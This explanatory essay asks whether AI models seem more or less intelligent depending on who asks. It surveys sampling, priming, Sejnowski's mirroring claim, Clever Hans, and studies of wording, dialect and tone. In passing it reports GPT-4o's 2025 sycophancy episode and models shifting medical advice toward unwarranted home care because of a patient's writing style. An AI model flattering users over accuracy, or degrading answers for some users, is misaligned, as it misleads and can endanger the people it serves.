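# Does an AI system's apparent intelligence depend on who is using it?

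## What apparent intelligence is and how a user can affect it

Two people can put the same exam question to the same AI model and get different answers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste set questions into their own accounts. The answers to one multiple-choice question in college medicine included all four options. A user who saw the right answer and a user who saw a wrong one would form different impressions of how much medicine the system knows.

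Apparent intelligence is how competent a system seems to the person using it. It depends on the system's answers and on how that person judges them, and the user has some influence over both. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski goes further and suggests that a language model mirrors the intelligence of whoever questions it. How large the user's influence is, and how much of it is chance, are empirical questions. Understanding the experiments on them requires a rough idea of how a model produces an answer.

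### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in some text, called its context, and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time until the model produces an end marker.

The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. So two people who send identical text to the same model can get different answers, and so can one person who asks twice. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, whoever asks. If two users each ask once, the chance that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A single pair of conflicting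 answers therefore doesn't show that the model treats people differently. The same caution applies to the medicine question, because Wang and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which the models' answers already varied without a user involved.

The context usually contains more than the user typed. A chat service resends the earlier turns of the conversation and may insert stored notes about the user. The system prompt comes before all of this. It is an instruction, normally hidden from users, from the company that runs the service or from a developer who has built an application on the model. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model simply answers no, whereas by default it would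 describe both sides. OpenAI notes that this user may not know that the developer has changed the default.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting base model may follow a question with another question as readily as with an answer. Developers then train it further, partly by having people score or compare replies and making the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model can learn to agree. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, describes one such case. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's own account mentioned changes intended to make better use of user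 feedback.

Training is over by the time someone types a question, and the weights are the same for everyone using that version of the model. Any difference a user makes to the answer must therefore come through the text in the context, or through the version, settings and tools that the service supplies.

### Capability, performance and apparent intelligence

A model's capability is what it can do under specified conditions, while its performance is what it actually does on a given occasion, for a given user. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated competence from its expression on a particular occasion. The paper illustrates it with a child taking a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that another person can believe something untrue. She may fail only because the wording of the question confuses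 her. Similarly, a base model can fail because it cannot produce a reply in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the incorrect one.

Researchers disagree about how much a model must do before they credit it with a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that declines to answer has arguably not tried, so it could refuse and still have the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter. It requires an average score that stays above a baseline across many questions and prompts, even when the wording changes slightly, so one lucky phrasing would not be enough. It allows that a capability may be latent, meaning that prompting or direct intervention in the model can bring it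 out without new training.

The looser account suits someone who worries about what a skilled user could get a model to do, and the stricter one suits someone who has to rely on the model. The phrase "under specified conditions" is compatible with both, provided that the evaluator specifies the conditions, including who asks and how. Specifying them matters because, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out, an evaluator sees only performance on particular tasks and has to infer the capability from a variety of such data. If all the data come from one kind of asker, the inference is weak for any other kind.

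Apparent intelligence depends partly on the observer. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing wrote that how far we regard a thing as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. In the same passage, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes at length, he added that we are hardly tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict, so one person may consider an object intelligent when another does not. He then described a small chess experiment, a version of which he had carried out. A judge plays against a human and against a "paper machine", a person who mechanically follows written rules, and may find it hard to tell the two opponents apart.

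How much Turing meant by this is disputed. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) argues that our response is part of the concept of intelligence, much as some philosophers hold that it is part of the concept of beauty. The article rejects two other readings of Turing, that he was making the mild point that every judgement needs a judge and that he was warning that observers make mistakes. The first would not explain why he treated intelligence as a special case, and the second fits badly with his later imitation game, in which a machine succeeds exactly when the interrogator takes it for a human. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists the view that intelligence depends on our response beside two rivals. One is that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. The other is that success in the game is evidence that a machine imitates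 or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking brain.

In the article's formulation of the response-based reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an *average* interrogator, one without expertise in machines, in a game that allows almost any topic. This is only a sufficient condition, since Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. One gullible or hostile user's impression therefore can't establish whether a model is intelligent, and the reading does not imply that a model is intelligent for one user and unintelligent for another. On any of these readings, there is good reason to record a user's impression separately from whether the answers were right.

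### The routes by which a user enters a score

For questions that have a right answer, the expected score of model $m$ for user $u$ is the average, over $N$ questions, of the probability of a correct reply:

$$S(m,u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}P(\text{correct}\mid m,\,q,\,w_{uq},\,c_{uq},\,i_{uq},\,h_u,\,s_u)$$

Here $w$ is the user's wording of question $q$, $c$ is the user cues (anything in the context that suggests who the user is), $i$ is the information the user supplies with the question, and $h$ is the text the service has stored about the user. The system served, $s$, is the version, settings, tools and hidden instructions behind the model's name.

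Because the formula uses probabilities, $S$ is the average score that a user would approach over many repetitions, and the score from a single sitting may be higher or lower. *The Master Key Hypothesis* uses a very similar expression, an expected score over a range of questions and prompts, but it pools all the prompts, while the subscript $u$ here separates them by user.

An average score can hide a large effect on a few questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly when Ann asks, so her expected score is 0.80. Ben's messages contain a cue that halves this chance on two of the questions and doesn't affect the other eight. His expected score is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 10, or 0.72. That is only eight percentage points below Ann's, even though the model is half as likely to answer those two questions correctly for him.

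A user's wording can affect the answer even when the underlying question is the same. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in a short, accurate definition of the US electoral college, asks for an opinion and adds that the definition seems "kind of bad". OpenAI approves a reply that still calls the definition accurate and rejects one that agrees it is lacking. Without the user's remark, the model would have had no criticism to agree with.

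A description of the user can make a model's answer worse even when the question stays the same. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put one-line self-descriptions in front of factual questions. A model correctly named the Danube when asked only which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe. When the user was first described as an orthodontist who gives career guidance to students, the model replied that its knowledge was in dentistry and named no river. It had apparently taken the description of the user for a description of itself. This confusion was rare, occurring 35 times in a sample of 2,000 questions on which the self-description had changed whether the answer was right. But it shows that a model can fail to give a user an answer it is able to give.

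A more ordinary way users affect apparent intelligence is through the information they provide. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. If the photograph is blurry, OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name of the medication rather than guess. A user who sends a clear photograph gets an answer straight away.

Stored text can affect a model's answer without the user seeing it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. A model with no other information should ask which team the user means or cover the possibilities. With a stored note that the user supports San Francisco, it can give that team's roster immediately.

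The system a user is served can affect the answer, for example by including web search. For a question about the population of Paraguay, OpenAI approves a reply that uses web search and gives about 6.97 million for January 2025, and rejects one that repeats the 2022 census figure of about 6.11 million. If a service offers search only to some users, the others depend on what the model retained from training.

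In real conversations, several of these routes often operate at once. A doctor who asks about a drug will tend to use technical terms, reveal her profession and mention the dose, all in one sentence. If she gets a better answer than a patient does, an evaluator cannot tell from that comparison alone which of the three made the difference. An experiment has to hold some of these factors fixed while varying another.

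The user's judgement of the reply is a sixth route, which is not in the formula because it does not change the answer. If a system gives a fluent but mistaken explanation of how two drugs interact, a pharmacist may spot the mistake and think poorly of the system, while another reader is impressed. The system's apparent intelligence differs between them even though the text and its score are the same. A judgement cannot change the reply it is about, but it can affect later ones. If the pharmacist objects, her objection becomes part of the context and may change the next reply. If the developer collects her rating, it may help to shape a later model.

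### When a difference counts as an inconsistency

A good assistant should answer some questions differently for different users. A restaurant recommendation, for example, can reasonably depend on where the user lives and what she eats. A difference between users is an inconsistency in measured capability only when the right answer is the same for everyone, as it is for the boiling point of water at sea level.

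Akpinar and colleagues build their experiments on the same premise. They hold that the correctness of an answer to a purely objective question should not depend on the asker's identity, preferences, expertise or beliefs, although the model may adapt its phrasing and complexity. A child and a chemist can get different explanations of boiling as long as both get the right temperature. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a related rule that the factual content of a reply to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases the question. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target that the company trains toward, and the GPT-4o episode shows that a model can fall short of the rule.

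Sorting questions by this criterion takes some work. Akpinar and colleagues ran their test questions through two automatic classifiers and kept only those that both classified as objective. One classifier was trained on questions that people had labelled as subjective or objective, and the other was a language model given examples. The filter removed 1.4% of a sample of general trivia but 19.1% of a sample of biomedical research questions, which suggests that even a scientific test can contain many questions that are not clearly objective. Leaving out a few words can also make the correct answer depend on the user. For example, without the words "at sea level", the question about boiling water has a different correct answer for someone in Denver, where the air pressure is lower.

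The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. The pill is the same whoever photographs it, but a model that responds to a blurry photograph by asking for the pill's name is responding sensibly to worse evidence, so the gap between the two users comes from what they supplied. Chance can also produce a gap on an objective question, as the 42% example showed. The orthodontist's question, by contrast, was complete, and the river is the same for everyone, so the remaining step is to repeat both versions often enough to rule out chance.

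## Whether a model reflects the intelligence of its questioner

Sejnowski first suggested that a language model mirrors its questioner in a 2022 paper. He had read three published interviews with language models, and the interviewers had formed very different opinions of the machines. He proposed that the interviews may have revealed more about the interviewers than about the models. He called this a reverse Turing test, since Turing's test uses a conversation to assess the machine. His later slides, *Brains and AI*, reproduce parts of all three interviews.

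Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, tested the company's conversational model LaMDA with a story about three children in a playground. Lucy picks a dandelion and gives it to Mateo with a glance at Ramesh, Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA replied that Lucy may feel slighted, and that Ramesh may be pleased she is learning that Mateo is not always a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas thought this reply showed a high level of social understanding.

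The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked OpenAI's GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. Its answers included a record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel, and the claim that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*.

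Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at the company to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA generated a reply saying it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person, which Lemoine came to believe.

Sejnowski points out that the interviewers who reached opposite verdicts had opened their conversations with different text. The opening text influences how a language model responds, an effect he calls priming. He argues that the verdicts may therefore have differed because the interviewers did, and that the intelligence each found or failed to find may have been his own, reflected back. The conclusion appears in the slides without the "may", as "LLMs mirror the intelligence of the interviewer".

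### What the three interviews can support

The verdicts probably weren't opposed. Agüera y Arcas was judging whether LaMDA could follow what one child thinks about another, Hofstadter whether GPT-3 has any idea what it is talking about, and Lemoine whether LaMDA has experiences. A model could follow the playground story, fall for the nonsense questions and have no experiences, in which case Agüera y Arcas and Hofstadter would both be right and Lemoine would be wrong.

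Both favourable interviews were with LaMDA and the unfavourable one was with GPT-3, so a difference between the models would explain the pattern just as well as a difference between the interviewers. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Each interviewer also knew he was talking to a machine, chose his own questions and judged the answers himself. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a controlled alternative in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each participant questioned a person and a model at the same time and had to say which was which. With three current systems, participants did no better than chance. The models achieved this only "when suitably prompted", which supports Sejnowski's view that the opening text is important. But the researchers supplied that text, so any effect it had did not reflect the participants.

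Hofstadter's interview also fits poorly with the conclusion that a model mirrors its interviewer's intelligence. If it did, a distinguished cognitive scientist should have received intelligent answers, but he received silly ones because he deliberately asked silly questions. Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), which mistakenly credits the Channel question to Sejnowski, attributes the answer to the use of "walking" instead of "swimming". On that explanation, GPT-3 was responding to a word in the question, not to the questioner's intelligence.

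Sejnowski ran a small experiment of his own. He asked GPT-3 the Channel question and another of Hofstadter's, about when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, under two opening prompts. Both described a highly intelligent question-answering bot, and one added that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. Without that instruction, GPT-3 gave a walking record of 10 hours and 33 minutes and dated the bridge's journey to 1978. With it, GPT-3 replied "Nonsense" to both and still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona. Sejnowski was the interviewer both times, so the experiment shows the effect of an instruction but can't show the effect of an interviewer's intelligence.

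In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, contributors tried a similar instruction with mixed results. When one used it, GPT-3 dismissed a sensible question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Another repeated the question and usually got names, though apparently the wrong ones.

A third contributor objected that the instruction gives away part of the answer. He guessed that a model would normally put the chance that a question is nonsense at about one in 10,000, and at about one in three after the instruction. Suppose it calls a question nonsense only when the probability reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Starting from one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, it needs evidence that is 8 times likelier if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Starting from one in 10,000, the evidence must be about 40,000 times likelier. A crude clue,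 such as two words that rarely occur together, might be enough after the instruction but far too weak without it. If these guesses are anywhere near right, a user who warns of nonsense supplies part of the answer, which is a modest version of what Sejnowski suggests.

Lemoine's interview is the best example of mirroring, because his question contained its own answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that under a different prompt LaMDA would "happily report a completely different inner experience". Although Lemoine chose the role, LaMDA generated its own replies, and Aaronson added in *Alright, so here are my comments…* that it could play a self-reflective AI believably for long stretches.

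### The strong claim and the case of Clever Hans

"Mirroring" can refer to two claims that require different evidence. The strong claim is that a model contributes no competence, so anything intelligent in its answers came from the questioner. The weak claim is that a model matches the level of the text it receives. Sejnowski's slogan suggests the strong claim. The Salk Institute also reports that he compared chatbots to bicycles, which are wonderful for people who know how to ride, but this comparison requires only the weak claim.

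In the early 1900s, psychologists tested a version of the strong claim on a horse. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was away, which ruled out deliberate signalling by the owner. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his investigation in 1907, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. For an addition, two people each whispered one number to the horse, so that neither knew the total. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when nobody did. Pfungst worked out that Hans was responding to the questioners' posture. They leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and straightened, without realising it, when the count reached the right number.

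If a language model's competence comes from the questioner, it should likewise disappear when the questioner lacks it. The decisive test is therefore to ask a question whose answer the questioner doesn't know but can check independently. For example, a person who has no idea how to factorise 8,051 can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If the model replies with 83 and 97, she can confirm the answer with a calculator, but she could not have hinted at it because she did not know it.

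A language model is easier to test than a horse in one respect. Pfungst had to discover a cue in the questioner's posture that nobody had noticed, but every cue that a text-only model receives is in its context, so an evaluator who has the whole context can search it for the answer. Agüera y Arcas had never written that dandelions are yellow, but when he asked LaMDA what Mateo would find when he opened his hand, it described a crushed yellow flower.

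A small chess experiment comes close to Pfungst's condition. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models only to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games between people, without giving them the rules. The larger model scored 64%, counting draws as half, against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying old games. The only new information it received during a game was its opponent's moves, and nobody told it how to answer them.

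Comparisons between models on identical questions lead to the same conclusion. ARC-AGI-2 is a fixed set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, then apply it. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in a table that OpenAI published in September 2026. The later score is self-reported, and the two runs may have differed in settings and computing effort. The puzzles' designers also know the answers, unlike the questioners in Pfungst's blind tests, but any hint they let slip was available to both models. If all the competence came from the questioner, the two models should have scored roughly the same, but their scores differ by 92 percentage points.

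Hofstadter himself later made an informal comparison of this kind. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he admits that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. One of the LessWrong contributors also reported that ChatGPT, released after the interview, handled the trick questions without being warned about nonsense. In both cases, the models had changed without the questioner contributing more.

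The strong claim that a model's apparent intelligence reflects its questioner's is false for current models. A model's answers may well reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote its training text, but those people are not the ones asking the questions, so this does not make apparent intelligence depend on the user.

### Why a text predictor would match the level of its input

The weak claim is much more plausible, because predicting the next words well requires taking account of how good the text has been so far. A careful question in a technical forum tends to attract careful answers, and a program full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

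Suppose, to simplify, that all text on some subject comes from experts, who get a certain point right 90% of the time, and novices, who get it right 40% of the time. A model that predicts the text perfectly will get the point right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{text})=0.9\,P(\text{expert}\mid\text{text})+0.4\,P(\text{novice}\mid\text{text})$$

If the prompt suggests an 80% chance that an expert wrote it, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 80%. If the chance is only 20%, the result is 50%. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but its performance differs because it is continuing the text each person began.

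Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on computer code, wrote worse code when the prompt contained mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) compared prompts containing subtle bugs with clean ones and tested whether the resulting programs worked. It warns that when a user's code has subtle mistakes, Codex may suggest code that looks good but is wrong, even though it is capable of better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller versions did, but that the bugs lowered their results by more.

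Some failures on buggy input are not cases of level matching. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a test in which other models had to finish a partly written function. On one set of problems, they passed 41.1% to 54.9% at the first attempt when the partial code was sound, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. That was worse than the 3.9% to 9.3% they passed with no partial code. In 90% of instances, however, the models' usual completions were the same with the bug as without it. They had carried on as normal from the buggy code rather than starting to write like a worse programmer. A user who had introduced the bug would have thought poorly of the model either way.

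Chess players have a numerical skill rating, called Elo, which makes it possible to test whether the chess models represent a player's skill. Karvonen trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity partway through a game whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a model with random weights, so some of that accuracy didn't depend on the model's training. But the trained model had evidently learned information about players' skill, even though it wasn't explicitly trained to do so.

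He then tested whether the model used this information. He averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added a scaled version of this difference, a "skill vector", to the model's activity as it played. In ordinary games against Stockfish, this raised the larger model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector instead lowered the score to 11.9%.

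In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger model scored only 16.7%, and the skill vector raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen argues that the random opening resembled the play of weak players, so the model continued at that level. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill, which supports his explanation. The skill vector recovered only part of the lost performance, and unusual positions may also be harder for the model for other reasons. Still, the model was already capable of much of the missing performance, which the preceding text had suppressed.

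Both of these are older models that were close to pure text predictors. Today's assistants are further trained on which replies people prefer, which should favour a correct answer to a badly written question. Experiments on the assistants themselves are needed to find out how much level matching remains after that training. These include persona tests, which change the description of the asker but keep the question the same.

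### The education level of prompts and replies

Data on how people use current assistants show a pattern that looks like mirroring. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, analysed conversations from November 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI use. The sample held roughly a million conversations from its chat service and a million transcripts from software connected to the model, according to the summary in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Claude estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompts and, separately, the replies. Anthropic found a "very high correlation" between the two, in a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about online education. Anthropic took this to suggest that how people prompt an AI determines how effective it can be.

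The correlation between the education levels of prompts and replies is weaker evidence than it seems that a model reflects its questioner's intelligence. Years of education measure how sophisticated the language is, not whether the content is correct. A confused explanation of enzyme kinetics may take a university education to follow, while a child can read the correct answer "Paris". Downes notes that in the same data, Claude's success rate was lower on tasks that called for more education, though Claude itself judged whether it had completed each task. Claude also rated both the prompts and the replies, so a quirk in how it rates certain subjects would push both ratings in the same direction.

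The correlation may also come from the tasks people bring. When someone pastes in a commercial lease and asks what a clause means, the prompt is hard to read mostly because of the lease, and an accurate reply has to use some of the same vocabulary. Someone who asks for last night's football score will get a simple reply however well educated she is. Anthropic's follow-up report gives this explanation some support. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that the education level of prompts fell from 12.21 years in November 2025 to 11.92 in February 2026, and that, in Anthropic's view, simple factual queries, such as those about sports and weather, had become more common since early 2025. Such a shift would lower the level of both prompts and replies even if no user's writing changed.

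Level matching would produce the same correlation, so the usage data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. An experiment could distinguish between them by keeping the task fixed and changing only how the user writes.

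## The same question in different words

To run such an experiment, a researcher takes test questions with known answers, rewrites them systematically and gives a model both versions. Rewriting a question without changing its meaning is difficult. If a paraphrase leaves out a needed number, nobody could answer the question, and the model's failure will make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

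### Layout and paraphrase

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes early work in which Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing, capital letters and separators. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues varied the phrasing instead, across 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test items. A later paper, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), reported that changing only the separator between worked examples in the prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. Few people type worked examples into a chatbot, though they are common in tests.

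Some of this sensitivity came from the marking. If a marking program accepts only "B" and the model replies "the second option", the program counts a correct answer as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to such rigid marking, and concluded that modern models handle different templates better than researchers had believed.

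In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mark answers more flexibly, but rewording still changed some of the answers. They took 500 problems from each of three tests and reworded each problem about 20 times. One problem about the total thickness of four books became a polite request in one version and a story about an artist's studio in another. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

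The 38.2% figure is compatible with a small average loss. If a model had a 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions, independently, it would solve all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The researchers also used language models to write the rewordings and check that the answers still held, and did not compare those checks with human judgement. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports the average loss, which is more useful. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on paraphrased questions, even though paraphrasing turned some wrong answers into right ones.

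### Spelling mistakes and hesitant language

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether models respond to details with no medical significance. They took cancer patients' questions and health questions from Reddit, and altered them in nine ways, for example by adding typing mistakes, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or "colourful" (more dramatic or informal) language. They gave the original and altered messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model. From each reply, they recorded whether it advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

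A model may change its advice even when it receives the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which that happened. Typing mistakes changed the advice on whether patients should manage at home in an additional 7.0% of cases, hesitant language in 9.8% and colourful language in 12.9%. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home, but in the paper that range covers changes in either direction.

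Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but models more often made the dangerous error of wrongly switching to advising home care. Hesitant language raised the rate of this error by 2.3 percentage points, and colourful language by 5.9. Accuracy did fall on a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases, where the model had to name the disease. Typing mistakes lowered it by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on how the researchers presented the case.

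Style may be evidence too, since a patient who writes in a panic may be in more pain, so Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, also gave altered messages to doctors. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view on 91.7% of decisions about the original messages, but this fell by 10.1 points when the language became more colourful. The researchers then kept only the cases in which most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. On average across changes in tone and in the patient's gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8.

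The models in the later experiment tended to recommend too much care, whereas altered messages in the earlier one had led models to recommend too little. Style affected the advice in both experiments, but in different directions, so a patient could not predict from these results whether an anxious message would lead a model to recommend more care or less.

### Dialect and second-language English

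The most careful experiment on dialect is *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired 13 speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, to rewrite 1,216 questions in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers of the dialect checked that the rewritten questions sounded natural, and people who did not speak it checked that no essential information was missing. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% in standard English to 71.6% in the dialect. The score of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%, a smaller but still statistically significant drop.

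About nine of the 11.6 points GPT-4o lost overall came from the 240 planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step, the planning score in the dialect rose to 66.2%, and the overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. GPT-4o could therefore do much of what it had seemed unable to do in the dialect.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found comparable losses on 2,850 exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 7.6 points in science and technology and by 14.2 in social science. In this study, a language model converted the questions into the dialect. When the researchers had them converted back, they measured 93.7% equivalence in meaning with the originals, so information lost in conversion may explain part of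 the drop.

The effect persists in at least one more recent commercial model. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite MMLU questions in beginner's English, with features typical of speakers of eight other languages. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original questions, 73.7% on the version typical of French speakers and 68.8% on the version typical of Arabic speakers. Heavy typing mistakes in otherwise standard English lowered the score less, to 80.8%.

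These losses of 12 to 17 points probably overstate what most second-language speakers experience. The researchers chose the lowest level of English to make any effect easy to see, and a program that simplifies a law question may remove a distinction the answer depends on. The results show that the problem was still present in ChatGPT-5.2, but OpenAI has since released newer models, and the results can't show how large the problem is in the latest ones.

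A user's fluency also affects the replies to writing tasks that have no single right answer. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 openly available models on requests for writing help, in English of varying fluency. The models largely avoided copying spelling mistakes, but requests with poorer organisation or vocabulary received replies that were poorer in the same respects. This resembles the level matching seen in the chess models. The effect was small. Improving one aspect of a request by one step on a four-step scale raised the reply's quality score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. A language model assigned these scores, which agreed only moderately with people's.

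A dialect also gives clues about who the writer is, so a lower score might come from the model's trouble with the wording or from its associations with that kind of person. Persona tests can separate these explanations because they keep the wording fixed.

### Politeness and rudeness

Experiments on politeness contradict one another. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o scored 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a gap equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) mostly found the opposite with models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. Accuracy was higher with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and lower in five. A 2026 paper also titled *Mind Your Tone* tested four models and found that some, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better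 with rude prompts.

An experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School suggests why such results vary. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 198 very difficult science questions. They asked each one 100 times beginning with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer the following question". The share of questions the model usually got right differed by about four percentage points, which could easily have been chance. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the share was 6.6 points higher with "please", but the difference vanished when the researchers counted only questions the model got right at least 90 times out of 100.

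Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than overall accuracy. Changing the opening shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were the most extreme of 198 questions, so they are not typical. But chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, because with 100 attempts per version it would rarely produce a difference of more than about 15 points on a given question. The two openings produced similar totals partly because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

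This cancelling matters little to someone comparing two models on a long test. But a user who asks one question, gets a wrong answer and leaves may think the model is incompetent, even though a different opening would usually have produced the right answer.

### Whether wording effects are random noise

If politeness helps on one question and hurts on the next, a sceptic could say that wording adds only random noise. The objection is partly right. Whether it applies depends on whether a person's wording pushes the score in a consistent direction. For a user whose style is $g$, the chance of a correct answer to question $q$ in wording $w$ can be split into three parts:

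$$P(\text{correct}\mid q,w)=p_q+a_g+e_{qw}$$

Here $p_q$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $q$ in a standard wording, $a_g$ is the average change in that chance for people who write in style $g$, and $e_{qw}$ is the remaining effect of wording $w$ on question $q$. By definition, $e_{qw}$ averages to zero over many questions.

Suppose $e_{qw}$ is typically about 20 percentage points, up or down. Its average over 100 independent questions will then typically be about 20/√100, or 2 points. But if $a_g$ is −5 points, it stays at −5 points however many questions are asked. A person who rephrases a question in several ways mostly samples different values of $e_{qw}$, which is the noise the sceptic has in mind. Someone who always writes in a dialect that lowers the score can't remove $a_g$ by asking again in that dialect.

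On this division, "please" and "I order you" differed mainly in $e_{qw}$ for GPT-4o. African American English had a negative $a_g$ for nearly every model that Lin and colleagues tested. Thirteen people did the rewriting, so one writer's habits are unlikely to explain it. The disadvantage is systematic, but it is an average over the group's questions, so an individual speaker of the dialect might still get a better answer on a particular question than someone who asks it in standard English.

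### Guesses, false assumptions and objections

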